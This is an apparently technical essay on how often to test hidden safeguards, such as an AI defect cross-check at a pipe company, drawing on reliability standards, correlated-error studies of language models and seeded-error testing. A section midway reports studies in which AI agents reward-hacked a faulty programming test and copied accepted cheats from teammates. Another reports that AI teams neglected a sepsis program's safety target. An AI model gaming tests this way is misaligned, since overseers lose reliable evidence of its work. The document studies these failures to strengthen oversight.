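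Aircraft maintenance often has another advantage, which is that a demand exposes the dead device. Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues, in *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, present a model of this kind that Airbus commissioned. A device has two states, working and failed. It moves from working to failed at the failure rate f. When a demand arrives and the device doesn't respond, someone notices and repairs it, so it moves back at the demand rate d. The probability that it is in the failed state t years after a test is

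f/(f + d) × (1 − e^(−(f + d) × t))

Without tests, the chance that a safeguard is in a failed state levels off at f/(f + d) rather than rising toward 100 percent. Here f is the rate at which the safeguard fails and d is the rate at which it is needed. For a relief valve that fails once in 5,000 flight hours and has to open once in 900, that chance is 15 percent. In an example with a fleet of ten aircraft, testing the valve every 500 hours gives a maintenance cost of about 19 cents per flight hour. By the example's cost formula, never testing it would cost about 25 cents, so the tests are worth doing, but skipping them would not seriously hurt the airline.

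If the cross-check worked like the valve, the first defect it missed would lead someone to notice that the cross-check had failed and repair it. With f = 0.5 and d = 10 a year, it would then be out of action 0.5/10.5 of the time, or just under 5 percent, even without tests. That is within the company's limit, which is why the Navy's equation set no maximum test interval.

In fact, nobody notices when a missed defect gets past the cross-check, so demands don't trigger repairs. This removes d from the formula for the state of the cross-check, and the probability that it is dead approaches 100 percent unless someone tests it. Over the first five years without tests, the AI would miss about 50 defects. About 32 of them would get past the cross-check, compared with about two if each demand exposed a dead cross-check.

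Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the average probability of failure on demand for systems with less than one demand a year. They describe a hidden failure as lasting until the next demand or test, whichever comes first, so the limit is probably there because frequent demands reveal failures much as tests do. The cross-check has ten demands a year, but T/(2M) still applies because demands that nobody notices do not reveal failures or reduce the need for tests.

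Some of the company's safeguards may be more like the valve. If a check against duplicate orders stops working, two crews will soon arrive at the same pipe, and one of them will complain. Before using any of these formulas, an evaluator should find out what people would see, and how soon, if the safeguard had failed when a demand arrived.

Leaks eventually expose some failures of the cross-check, if someone traces them. If staff traced every leak to the missing order on the day it happened, then checked and repaired the cross-check, the first leak would still come an average of about 8.7 months after the cross-check stopped. Without tests, the cross-check would be unavailable about 26 percent of the time. If staff traced only one leak in four, the average delay before they found the failure would grow to about a year and a half, and unavailability to 43 percent. Even very good investigation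 of leaks is therefore a poor substitute for testing every few weeks or months, and it finds the failure only after a leak has happened.

### Using the delay to catch up

Because the harm arrives slowly, staff can also rerun the repaired cross-check on the old reports after a failed test, and crews can fix most of the missed defects before they leak. An airline usually lacks this chance. The formulas above leave it out because they count every demand that gets past a failed safeguard as a loss.

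The extra calculation is short. If the cross-check has been dead for a time x, it has let through x/D missed defects. On average they have been in the plant for x/2, so each has leaked with a probability of about x/(2L), where L is the average latency. That makes x²/(2 × D × L) leaks for each failure of the cross-check. The average of x² over an interval is T²/3, and the cross-check fails 1/M times a year, so

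leaks before the catch-up, per year ≈ T²/(6 × M × D × L)

With L = 3 years and a test every 73 days, rerunning the cross-check after each failed test keeps the rate to about 0.011 leaks a year, or one in 90 years. Without this catch-up, the same schedule lets through about one missed defect every two years, and each will eventually leak unless someone finds it another way. The catch-up therefore prevents far more leaks than any plausible change in the test interval. With it, even yearly tests would allow only about one leak every four years from this cause.

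If the company always catches up, the cheapest interval also changes, to the cube root of 3 × M × D × L × C_test/C_miss. That is 96 days instead of 23, ignoring the cost of the rerun. The longer interval is right only if the crews reach the defects before they leak. When an AI's error does its damage within days, catching up prevents little of it, so the shorter interval is right.

### Correcting the failure rate from test results

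All of these intervals depend on M, and at first the company can only guess it. Engineers who install valves or gas detectors can begin with failure rates from industry handbooks. For a new cross-check in an AI system, the company's experience with similar software may be the best starting point. If it updates its software four times a year and about one update in eight has broken something comparable, M is about two years.

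Test results can then correct the guess. Mengert, Davin and Weinstock (1996), in *Procedure to Establish Inspection Intervals of Regularly Maintained In-Service Units*, written for the US Federal Railroad Administration, use the fact that the expected share of tests that find a failure is 1 − e^(−f × T). Suppose the company has tested the cross-check ten times, every 0.2 years, and found it dead once. Then

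f = −ln(1 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.53 failures a year

which corresponds to a mean time between failures of about 1.9 years, close to the original guess. The share of failed tests is also a quick check on unavailability, since it is about twice as large. A safeguard that is dead in one test out of ten is dead about 5 percent of the time.

One failure is very little evidence, though. A 2008 guideline on following up safety systems in process plants, from the Norwegian research organization SINTEF, includes a method for calculating a 90 percent confidence interval for the failure rate. For one failure in two years, the range is 0.026 to 2.4 failures a year. M could then be anything from 5 months to 39 years, and the test interval that keeps unavailability at 5 percent could be anything from 15 days to almost 4 years. More frequent tests would hardly narrow this range, because it depends mainly on how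 long the cross-check has been running and how often it has failed.

SINTEF therefore combines sparse results with the original estimate. In its standard version, the original estimate has the same weight as one failure observed over a period of M. For the cross-check, the new estimate is

(1 + failures found) / (2 years + years in service)

After two years and one failure, this gives 2/4 = 0.5 failures a year, so the company has no reason to change its schedule. It would give 0.25 with no failures and 1 with three. *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* (Vatn, 2024) adds some caution by using a higher rate, chosen so that the true rate has about a 70 percent chance of being below it. In the example this is 0.61 a year, which shortens the interval from 73 to 60 days. Vatn also gives old data less weight at each update, which seems sensible for software that people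 keep changing.

The SINTEF guideline has a stricter rule for halving the test interval. The new failure rate, calculated from operating experience alone, must be more than twice the original rate, and its whole confidence interval must lie above it. To meet this rule, the company would need to find the cross-check dead in four of the ten tests. That seems too slow here, because with three dead in ten, the best estimate is already that 1.6 missed defects a year get through, about three times the tolerated number. SINTEF wrote the guideline for oil and gas installations, where a test may require a plant shutdown and changing the schedule is a major decision. Changing the schedule requires less evidence when the test is software that is easy to run, so the company could use the combined estimate of one failure a year and test every 37 days.

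The stricter rule is more appropriate for a longer interval, because a mistake would leave the cross-check broken for longer. If the company finds no failures, it needs about 4.6 years of service, or 23 successful tests in a row, before the rule allows a longer interval. Operators with many identical devices gather enough evidence much faster. In one SINTEF example, a plant with 800 smoke detectors expects 11 failures in two years and finds only 2, which is enough to justify doubling the interval. Mengert and colleagues consider their procedure for resetting intervals unreliable for fewer than 100 units. A company with a single cross-check will have to rely on a rough estimate for years.

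If the company keeps the cross-check's nightly counts of compared reports, they will show the day the cross-check stopped, so staff need not assume that it was out of action for half the interval between tests. Staff should also find out why it stopped. If a change in the order numbers caused the failure, and the programmers have made sure that such a change can't break the cross-check again, the old failure rate is probably too high for the repaired version. But SINTEF counts only the time since a redesign, so a company that rewrites its cross-check every two years will never collect the 4.6 years of clean results it needs for a longer interval.

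## Checking whether the formula's assumptions hold for AI

The interval formula assumes that the pipe company's cross-check could fail on any day, independently of other checks. But the cross-check stopped working because a software update changed the format of the order numbers. Somebody could have looked up the update's date in advance, and the same update could have stopped a second cross-check that night. Both facts affect how often the company should test, and the second also limits how much protection it can gain by adding checks.

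### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety systems that contain electronics or software, divides failures into random and systematic ones. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes the definitions. A random hardware failure happens at a random time because the hardware has degraded. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. A relay with corroded contacts has failed randomly. The cross-check failed systematically, because it couldn't read the new order numbers and would have stopped on the same day whether it had been running for a week or ten years.

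Under this standard all software failures are systematic, and some engineers conclude that software has no failure rate. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper about particle accelerators, points out that software does not wear out and argues that nobody can directly measure its probability of failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0. In one of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. It runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, through 28 February 2020, and then fails the next day, which no average over those hours would have predicted.

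The usual reply is that the randomness comes from the inputs. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* accepts that software which fails on a particular input will always fail on it, but adds that inputs may arrive at random. Suppose the pipe company's AI misreads every report that describes rust in words without giving a measurement. Nothing about the AI is random, but nobody knows when an inspector will next write such a report. If inspectors write ten of these reports a year on average, independently of each other, the misreadings occur at random at the same average rate. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that such statistical methods have worked well for assessing the software in protection systems at British nuclear plants.

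The reply is weaker when successive inputs resemble each other. Bishop, of the London firm Adelard, found that software can fail on whole regions of neighboring inputs, so the probability of failure isn't constant in systems whose inputs change gradually. At the pipe company, one inspector may habitually leave out measurements. The AI would then miss several defects in the weeks when that inspector is on duty and hardly any in the rest of the year, although the average would still be ten.

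This reply is often unnecessary for AI models, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each task several times and scoring it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. An AI that misses the defect in a given report in one run out of three has a failure rate in the ordinary sense. The engineer has one too, because an ISO definition quoted in the IADC Lexicon's entry *Random Failure* includes human errors caused by inattention, stress or tiredness.

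So it makes sense to talk about the rate at which software mishandles cases. The test interval, however, depends on unavailability, which the chapter on IEC 61508 treats as a separate quantity. Software that is ready again before each new case is never unavailable, however often it answers wrongly. This is true of the AI with its 5 percent miss rate. Testing it every hour would not lower that rate, because there is nothing to repair between one report and the next. The cross-check, by contrast, stays broken until someone repairs it, and varied inputs don't make the date of its failure random, because that date usually depends on when somebody changed something.

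### Why the date of the test matters

In the extreme case, updates cause every failure. If there are four updates a year and one in eight stops the cross-check, the mean time between failures is still 2 years. If the company also tests the cross-check four times a year, then according to the formula, the cross-check is not working about 6 percent of the time.

If the company tests the day after each update, a broken cross-check stays broken for one day, and unavailability is about 0.1 percent. If it runs the same number of tests but does them the day before each update, a failure lasts for almost the whole quarter, and unavailability is about 12 percent. The formula's 6 percent is the average over all possible test dates, so it's right only if the test dates and update dates are unrelated. A company that sets both by the same quarterly calendar could be at either extreme without knowing it.

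### How little a clean record proves

Perhaps the company could skip these tests if its updates had never caused trouble. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how much a clean record is worth. They start with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate, update that observer's beliefs after a period t₀ without failures, and average over the failure rates that remain plausible. The probability that the software then runs for a further time t without failing is

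t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Civil aviation often requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. To establish even odds of a billion failure-free hours from observation alone, engineers would first have to watch the software run for a billion hours without a failure.

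The cross-check has a much easier target. After two years without a failure, it has a 91 percent chance, according to the formula, of surviving the 73 days until its next test. Littlewood and Strigini also consider separate trials, for which the expected chance of success after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). They apply this to software development methods, but it works for updates too. If the last five updates left the cross-check working, the expected chance that the next one will also do so is 6/7, or 86 percent, close to the company's own guess of seven in eight. To raise it to 99 percent, the company would need 98 harmless updates in a row, which would take more than 24 years.

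Someone with good reason to trust the software can start from a more favorable belief, but Littlewood and Strigini think people rarely have the evidence for a strong one. The calculation also counts only what happens in normal operation. A table in IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, requires 300 demands without a failure for 95 percent confidence at the lowest of the standard's four safety levels. That many successes would rule out a failure rate above one in 100 with the same confidence. At ten real demands a year, the company would need 30 years to reach 300. But it could run the cross-check on 300 old defect reports with their orders removed and have the result the same afternoon.

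Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but add that the main doubt is then whether people can trust the test set-up and whatever decides which answers are correct. The evidence also has to be collected again after some changes to the system. SINTEF restarts the count after a redesign, but Daniels and Tudor insist that any change to the software restarts it, unless someone can show that the change makes no difference.

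### Testing after every change

The practical solution is to test the safeguard after every change of model, prompt or data format, and to use the calendar only for failures that come without one. In the example the cross-check fails 0.5 times a year. Suppose 80 percent of those failures come with changes that the company knows about, and a test on the same day catches them. The remaining failures, perhaps from an expired password or a full disk, happen 0.1 times a year, so the mean time between them is 10 years. To keep unavailability at 5 percent, the calendar interval is

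T = 2 × 0.05 × 10 = 1 year

instead of 0.2 years. With four updates a year, the company runs four tests after updates and one on the calendar, or five in total, which is no more than before. It also gets better protection for the same work. Each test after an update will also find a password that has expired since the last one, so no failure lasts much longer than three months, and the cross-check is dead only about 1 percent of the time. The yearly test is really a backstop for years in which nothing changes.

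All this assumes that the test after an update catches every failure the update caused. If it catches only half, and a more thorough calendar test has to find the rest, the remaining failure rate is 0.3 a year and the calendar interval shrinks to four months.

The list of changes should include those that look too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues reordered data fields, changed date formats or reworded instructions, all without changing the meaning, and compared AI agents' accuracy on the same tasks before and after. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability, which includes this kind of robustness, had improved much less than accuracy. They did not study safeguards, but an AI reviewer that reads reports and order records faces the same kinds of change.

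Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. A supplier may replace a model under the same name, or a site may start using a new inspection form. Where the supplier allows it, the company can keep using one exact version of the model until it decides to switch. It can also run the same 20 old reports through the system every night and look into any answer that differs from the night before. Occasional differences are normal for a model whose answers vary, so a single one needs a rerun before anyone raises an alarm. Leap days and year-ends also belong on the list, even though they can cause problems without anyone changing anything.

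### Two safeguards that fail together

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. As Carrone recounts, a number in the navigation software became too large for the space set aside for it, and the navigation unit shut down. The rocket carried a backup unit, but it ran identical software on identical data and had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

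They often describe it with the beta-factor model, which splits the failures of a safeguard into those that affect it alone and those that stop all similar safeguards at the same moment. Beta is the share of the second group. Suppose the pipe company adds a second cross-check like the first and tests both on the same day every 0.2 years, so that each is dead 5 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are dead for (T/M)²/3 = 0.1²/3, or 0.33 percent of the time. (Multiplying 5 percent by 5 percent gives 0.25 percent, which is too low, because both cross-checks are most likely to be dead in the same days, just before a test.) If 30 percent of the failures are shared, beta is 0.3 and

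both dead = β × T/(2M) + ((1 − β) × T/M)²/3 = 1.5% + 0.16% ≈ 1.7%

This is five times the independent figure. A missed defect now gets past both cross-checks about once in six years rather than once in 30. With a single cross-check it happens once in two years, so the second one is still worth having. A third would add almost nothing, because nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from failures that would also keep the third check from working.

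Shared failures also take away much of the extra time between tests that a second safeguard seems to allow. The formula that gives a nine-month interval for two cross-checks has no term for shared failures. Under the RCM Handbook's general version for n safeguards, T = M × ((n + 1) × D/A)^(1/n), a third cross-check would lengthen the interval to 14 months. With a beta of 0.3, two cross-checks need a test about every six months. At that beta, no number of cross-checks would justify an interval longer than eight months, because by then shared failures alone use up the 5 percent.

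Testing the two cross-checks alternately helps more when they can fail from the same cause than when they fail independently. Whenever staff find that one has stopped working, they can look for the same fault in the other, so a shared failure lasts half as long. In the example, both would be out of service at the same time less than 1 percent of the time.

The 30 percent is invented, and the company would struggle to measure its own figure because it might see only one failure a year across both cross-checks. Instead, it can go through the worksheet and ask, for each way the first cross-check could fail, whether the second would fail with it. They may run on the same server, use the same order numbers, or take their settings from a file that one person edits. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* counts a layer of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it has no potential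 for common-cause failures with the others, so two programs that read the same order numbers do not qualify. Most of the causes on such a list are changes, however, so testing both cross-checks after every change should remove a large part of the shared failures first.

Another possible remedy is to have different people write the second cross-check. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 software experiment in which independently written versions of a program were each very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than would be expected by chance. They also cite a later analysis of the same data, which found that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times more reliable than a single version. Littlewood and Strigini explain why separate teams aren't enough. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input on which one version fails is probably a hard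 one, and the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

### Errors that language models share

The same explanation should apply when one language model checks another. A defect mentioned in half a sentence on page nine of a report is hard for any reader to catch. But beta describes safeguards that have stopped working, so it isn't the right measure here, where both safeguards are working and give the wrong answer to the same case.

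Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. The models are now old, and the measure is of little use to the pipe company, which needs to know how often both models are wrong. Its decision between "order" and "no action" has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

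Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for this. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors,

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

One study asked pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, whether claims from five datasets were true. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", both models in a pair accepted 13 percent of the false claims, compared with about 9 percent if their errors had been independent. The average correlation was 0.25.

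Suppose the pipe company adds a second AI that reads every report and, like the first, misses 5 percent of the defects. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.25 percent of the 200 defects, or one every two years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, both would miss 1.4 percent, or nearly three a year. The second AI would then catch seven of the first one's ten misses instead of nine or ten.

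Buying the second model from a different company may not reduce joint misses much. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the activations, that rate rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much. In the pipe example, lowering the correlation from 0.25 to 0.15 reduces the joint misses from 2.9 to 1.9 a year. Keeping the correlation at 0.25 but using a second reader that misses 2 percent instead of 5 reduces them to 1.7. However, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a more accurate model's errors might also be more correlated with the first one's.

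Some errors that two models share can be found even if nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked both models about each claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept that a report needs follow-up and also accept that it doesn't, each must have made a mistake. This method gives only a minimum for how many errors the models share, because it misses cases where both are consistently wrong, such as when they always say the rusted pipe is sound.

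The benefit of adding models levels off quickly after the second. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority of 100 human answers as the correct one. The average correlation between the models' errors, r, was 0.39. By a standard formula, k models are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1) × r) independent ones, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People also disagree about many of these items because they are ambiguous, which makes the test harder than judging most inspection reports. But Kohli found a similar figure of 2.0 when the task was to choose the better of two answers, which the panel did correctly up to 93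 percent of the time.

Even an estimate based on the average correlation between pairs can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2 percent. Seventeen problems are not many, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models. Still, an evaluator should not use measurements of pairs alone to calculate how often five AI reviewers will miss the same defect. Shared errors also distort estimates of how many defects two reviewers have both missed, since such estimates usually assume that the reviewers miss defects independently.

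### Cheating that spreads between agents

These studies gave each model its questions separately. When AI agents can read each other's work, one agent's failure can cause the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to recognize the test and return the answer it expected. An honest agent could accept the failed test or report the problem.

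With Vaid's main model, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated when the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent when it showed only honest work. In a later experiment with an older model, GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent. If two agents each cheat 9 percent of the time independently, both will cheat in 0.8 percent of cases. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat, both will cheat in 0.09 × 0.86, or 7.7 percent, of cases. An evaluator who tested the two agents separately and assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure nearly tenfold.

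Catching a cheat didn't stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents in the team chat worked much better if they came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent when the cheat was marked as accepted.

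Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each one saw the work of six neighbors and nothing was marked as accepted. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheating agents grew from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Because the failure rate rises while nobody intervenes, this breaks the assumption of a constant rate as well as the assumption of independence.

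The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so the company name is not a reliable guide to how a model will behave. The tasks were also unusual because an honest agent could never pass them. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. At the pipe company, the equivalent would be an agent that clears its queue by marking reports as duplicates in a log that other agents consult. It would be prudent to keep the checking agents away from that log and to remove rejected work from it. Vaid recommends studying whether removing rejected cheats works but has not yet tested it.

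### Checks that weaken other checks

A further kind of dependence arises when each member of a team leaves the checking to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which one to give up. The researchers ran each combination of model and team about 30 times.

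On the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points on two other models and 5 points or less on the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest on Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points on the others. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well its model does alone, or from how the same team did on another task.

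In the sepsis runs, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. These three differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents, but for much less of the gap in the news task. The labels also have a weakness, because the AI model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome before it labeled what the agents had noticed, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

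Srinivasan and colleagues divided one job among several agents, which differs from having two reviewers check the same report. But they also tried adding reviewers to the teams, in several arrangements, and this did not reliably help. In the pipe example, a second reviewer is useful only if both keep reading carefully. A single reader misses 5 percent of the defects. Two readers with independent errors together miss fewer than that as long as each misses less than 22 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, each must miss less than 14 percent. Two readers who each relax because of the other could miss that many, and the company would then pay for two reviewers but get no more protection than from one.

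The most reliable way to help the teams was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any part, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The pipe company could similarly make one person responsible for every missed defect, whichever check should have caught it, and let that person change any of the checks.

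## Designing a test that shows whether a safeguard still works

The test intervals in the earlier sections mostly assume that a test never overlooks a broken safeguard. That depends on what the tester does. Someone at the pipe company could log in every 73 days, see that the cross-check's program is running, and sign a form. But the program was still running after the update changed the order numbers, so this test would never have found the failure.

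### From the inspector's report to the repair crew

Efficient Plant recommends testing a machine's entire protective system, from the sensor to the part that acts, ideally by simulating the condition that should trigger it. To test a switch that should stop a machine when the oil pressure drops too low, the tester lowers the pressure and checks whether the machine stops. For a fire alarm, the tester blows smoke at the detector. Pressing the test button on a household smoke alarm can be a weaker test, because it may show only that the battery and siren work.

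The cross-check should respond to a defect report that has no repair order, so its test begins with an inspector's report and ends when the repair crew has a correct order. To create a report without an order, the tester plants a known error, called a seeded error, to see whether the safeguard catches it.

To test the cross-check, the tester uploads one report that describes a defect and cancels the order that the AI opens. Without the cancellation, the cross-check would usually have nothing to flag, because the AI recognizes 95 percent of defects and opens orders for them. The tester would have to upload about 20 such reports for the AI to miss one. The cross-check should flag the report on the eighth day, and someone should respond by opening a new order within another seven days. Once the new order is on the crew's list, the tester cancels it before anyone drives out to the pipe.

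This takes up to two weeks, which is too slow after a software update. For a same-day answer, the tester can backdate the report by eight days and check only that a flag reaches the right mailbox. In either case, it helps to record how far the planted error got. If the cross-check flagged it but nobody opened an order, the problem is with the company's staffing or mailboxes, not the software.

According to Carrone, safety standards require a full test, or proof test, to cover, among other things, every input device, the level at which each alarm trips, the response time, and every path through duplicated equipment. For the cross-check, this means planting an error at each site, because one site's upload can fail while the others work. The tester should also plant a report that is only five days old, to see whether the cross-check waits for the deadline. If the company has two cross-checks,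 each needs its own test, since a single flag shows only that at least one of them works.

### Planting, replaying and re-creating

The tester can also replay old cases with known answers, or re-create a failure that has happened before. The times in this table are rough guesses for the pipe company.

| | Seeded error | Replay of old cases | Re-creation of a past failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Upload a defect report and cancel its order | Run last year's 200 defect reports through a copy of the cross-check, without their orders | Change the format of the order numbers again, on a copy |
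| Cost | An hour per error, plus the time of whoever answers the flag | An afternoon for all 200, once someone has prepared them | A day or more per failure |
| Realism | High, if the error looks ordinary, because the live system and its staff take part | Genuine reports, but no live connections and no people | Exact for that failure, but no help with new ones |
| Main risk | A crew goes out to a sound pipe | The copy sends real orders by mistake | The tester breaks the live system |
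| Afterwards | Delete the report, the flag and any orders | Delete the copy's results | Discard the copy and check the live settings |

Reports of defects that a crew has already repaired are a good source of planted errors. The tester enters an old report under a new number, so the wording is genuine but no pipe is waiting for repair. Canceling the order for an unrepaired defect would be more realistic, but it could cause a leak that the cross-check should prevent.

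The tester needs a list of the planted reports, stored where neither the AI nor the engineer can see it. When the test ends, the tester deletes each listed report and everything it produced, then confirms that the number of reports removed equals the number planted. This matters most after a failed test, because nobody has flagged the false report, and if it stays in the files it could distort the defect statistics or end up in next year's replay. If the AI keeps a memory between sessions, the tester has to check that too. Staff should treat every flag as real until the tester tells them otherwise, or they may dismiss a genuine one as a test.

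Replay covers many cases with little effort, but only those whose answers somebody knows. If everyone missed a defect last year and it hasn't leaked yet, it isn't among the 200. The score will also be too high if programmers have used the same reports to improve the AI's instructions, so the company should set some aside for testing only.

Replay can also show that the data behind an old result has changed. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents a program that checks claims in research papers against the papers' own tables. When the program finds a contradiction, it saves the claim, the rule and every number it used, so anyone can rerun the check without the original files. In one case, it reported a contradiction because an AI tool had swapped two column headings while copying a table. After the researchers corrected the headings, a rerun no longer matched the saved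 result.

### Testing the tests

Planted and replayed errors test the cross-check itself. A tester can also find out whether the company's usual test of the cross-check works by breaking a copy of the cross-check in a known way and running the test on it. If the test finds nothing wrong, the company has been relying on a test that misses that failure.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how an operator with no formal training in software engineering used AI coding agents to build the software for a healthcare practice, including scheduling and payroll. She couldn't realistically check every line of code herself, so she relied heavily on tests, monitors and AI reviewers. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. The project routinely re-created the failures its tests were supposed to detect and confirmed that the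 tests then failed.

Even so, several checks were of little use. Some backup monitors confirmed only that intermediate steps had taken place, not that a usable backup existed. Under the sensor-to-action rule, testing a backup means restoring the data from it. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report's pass rate included only checks that had returned a result, so if two of ten checks stopped running and the other eight passed, it would show 100 percent.

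The study covers one operator and one system, and draws on two interviews and six months of project records. It can't show that this way of working led to fewer defects. But the failures are ordinary enough that an evaluator should look for them elsewhere, and a planted error would probably have exposed most of them.

### How many planted errors are enough

A cross-check that has stopped working misses every error, so one planted error is enough to reveal the failure. If the company planted an error every day, and someone's normal duties included checking that it was flagged, the failure would become evident within about a day.

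*The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) describes how relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when they detect a fault, communicate between the two ends of some lines. In one scheme, a relay sends a signal only when it detects a fault outside the line, so a broken channel stays hidden until such a fault occurs. In another, the relays send a continuous tone, so a break in the channel is noticeable immediately.

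Partial failures take more planted errors to find. If reports from half the sites no longer reach the cross-check, one error planted at a random site has a 50 percent chance of revealing the problem, and five have a 97 percent chance. If only one site in 20 is affected, the tester needs 59 errors at random sites for a 95 percent chance, but planting one error at each of the 20 sites is certain to reveal the problem. The tester should therefore use the worksheet's list of failures to decide where to plant errors.

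Random selection is better for measuring how often a reviewer misses errors. If the miss rate is p, the probability of catching all n planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below p, the tester needs enough errors to make this probability 5 percent or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show that a reviewer misses less than 5 percent of errors, a tester needs to plant 59 errors, and the reviewer needs to catch them all. A reviewer who misses 5 percent of errors would do that less than one time in 20, so a perfect score is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes 299 planted errors. If the reviewer misses one or two, the tester needs to plant more errors to support the same limit.

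| Planted errors missed | To show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A test that requires a perfect score would fail many good reviewers. A reviewer who misses only 1 percent of errors would fail a test with 59 planted errors about 45 percent of the time, but would fail 13 percent of the time with 124 planted errors and two misses allowed. The company has to choose the number of planted errors beforehand, because a tester who keeps adding errors until the result looks good no longer has 95 percent confidence in it.

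Software can easily handle even 299 errors, but 59 extra reports in every test would be a serious burden for the engineer, who might otherwise see a handful of real misses a year. The company could spread the reports over the year, but the test would then measure the engineer's average performance for that year. Detecting a decline during the year requires repeated measurements, which a later section covers.

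### Choosing the errors and the clean cases

These numbers apply only to errors like the planted ones. To test their program, He and colleagues planted 553 faults in tables from two papers. Each fault made a true comparison false. The program found all 553, so by the formula its miss rate would be below about 0.5 percent. But the test covered only two papers and four kinds of planted change, and the program may not work as well on other papers.

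The size of the errors matters too. In a smaller trial with 24 planted faults, He and colleagues varied how large a difference the program ignored. At 0.005 it still found all 24, and at 0.01 it missed 12. From 0.02 upward it found only the six faults in which two values had been swapped, so a test that planted only that kind of fault would have given every setting a perfect score.

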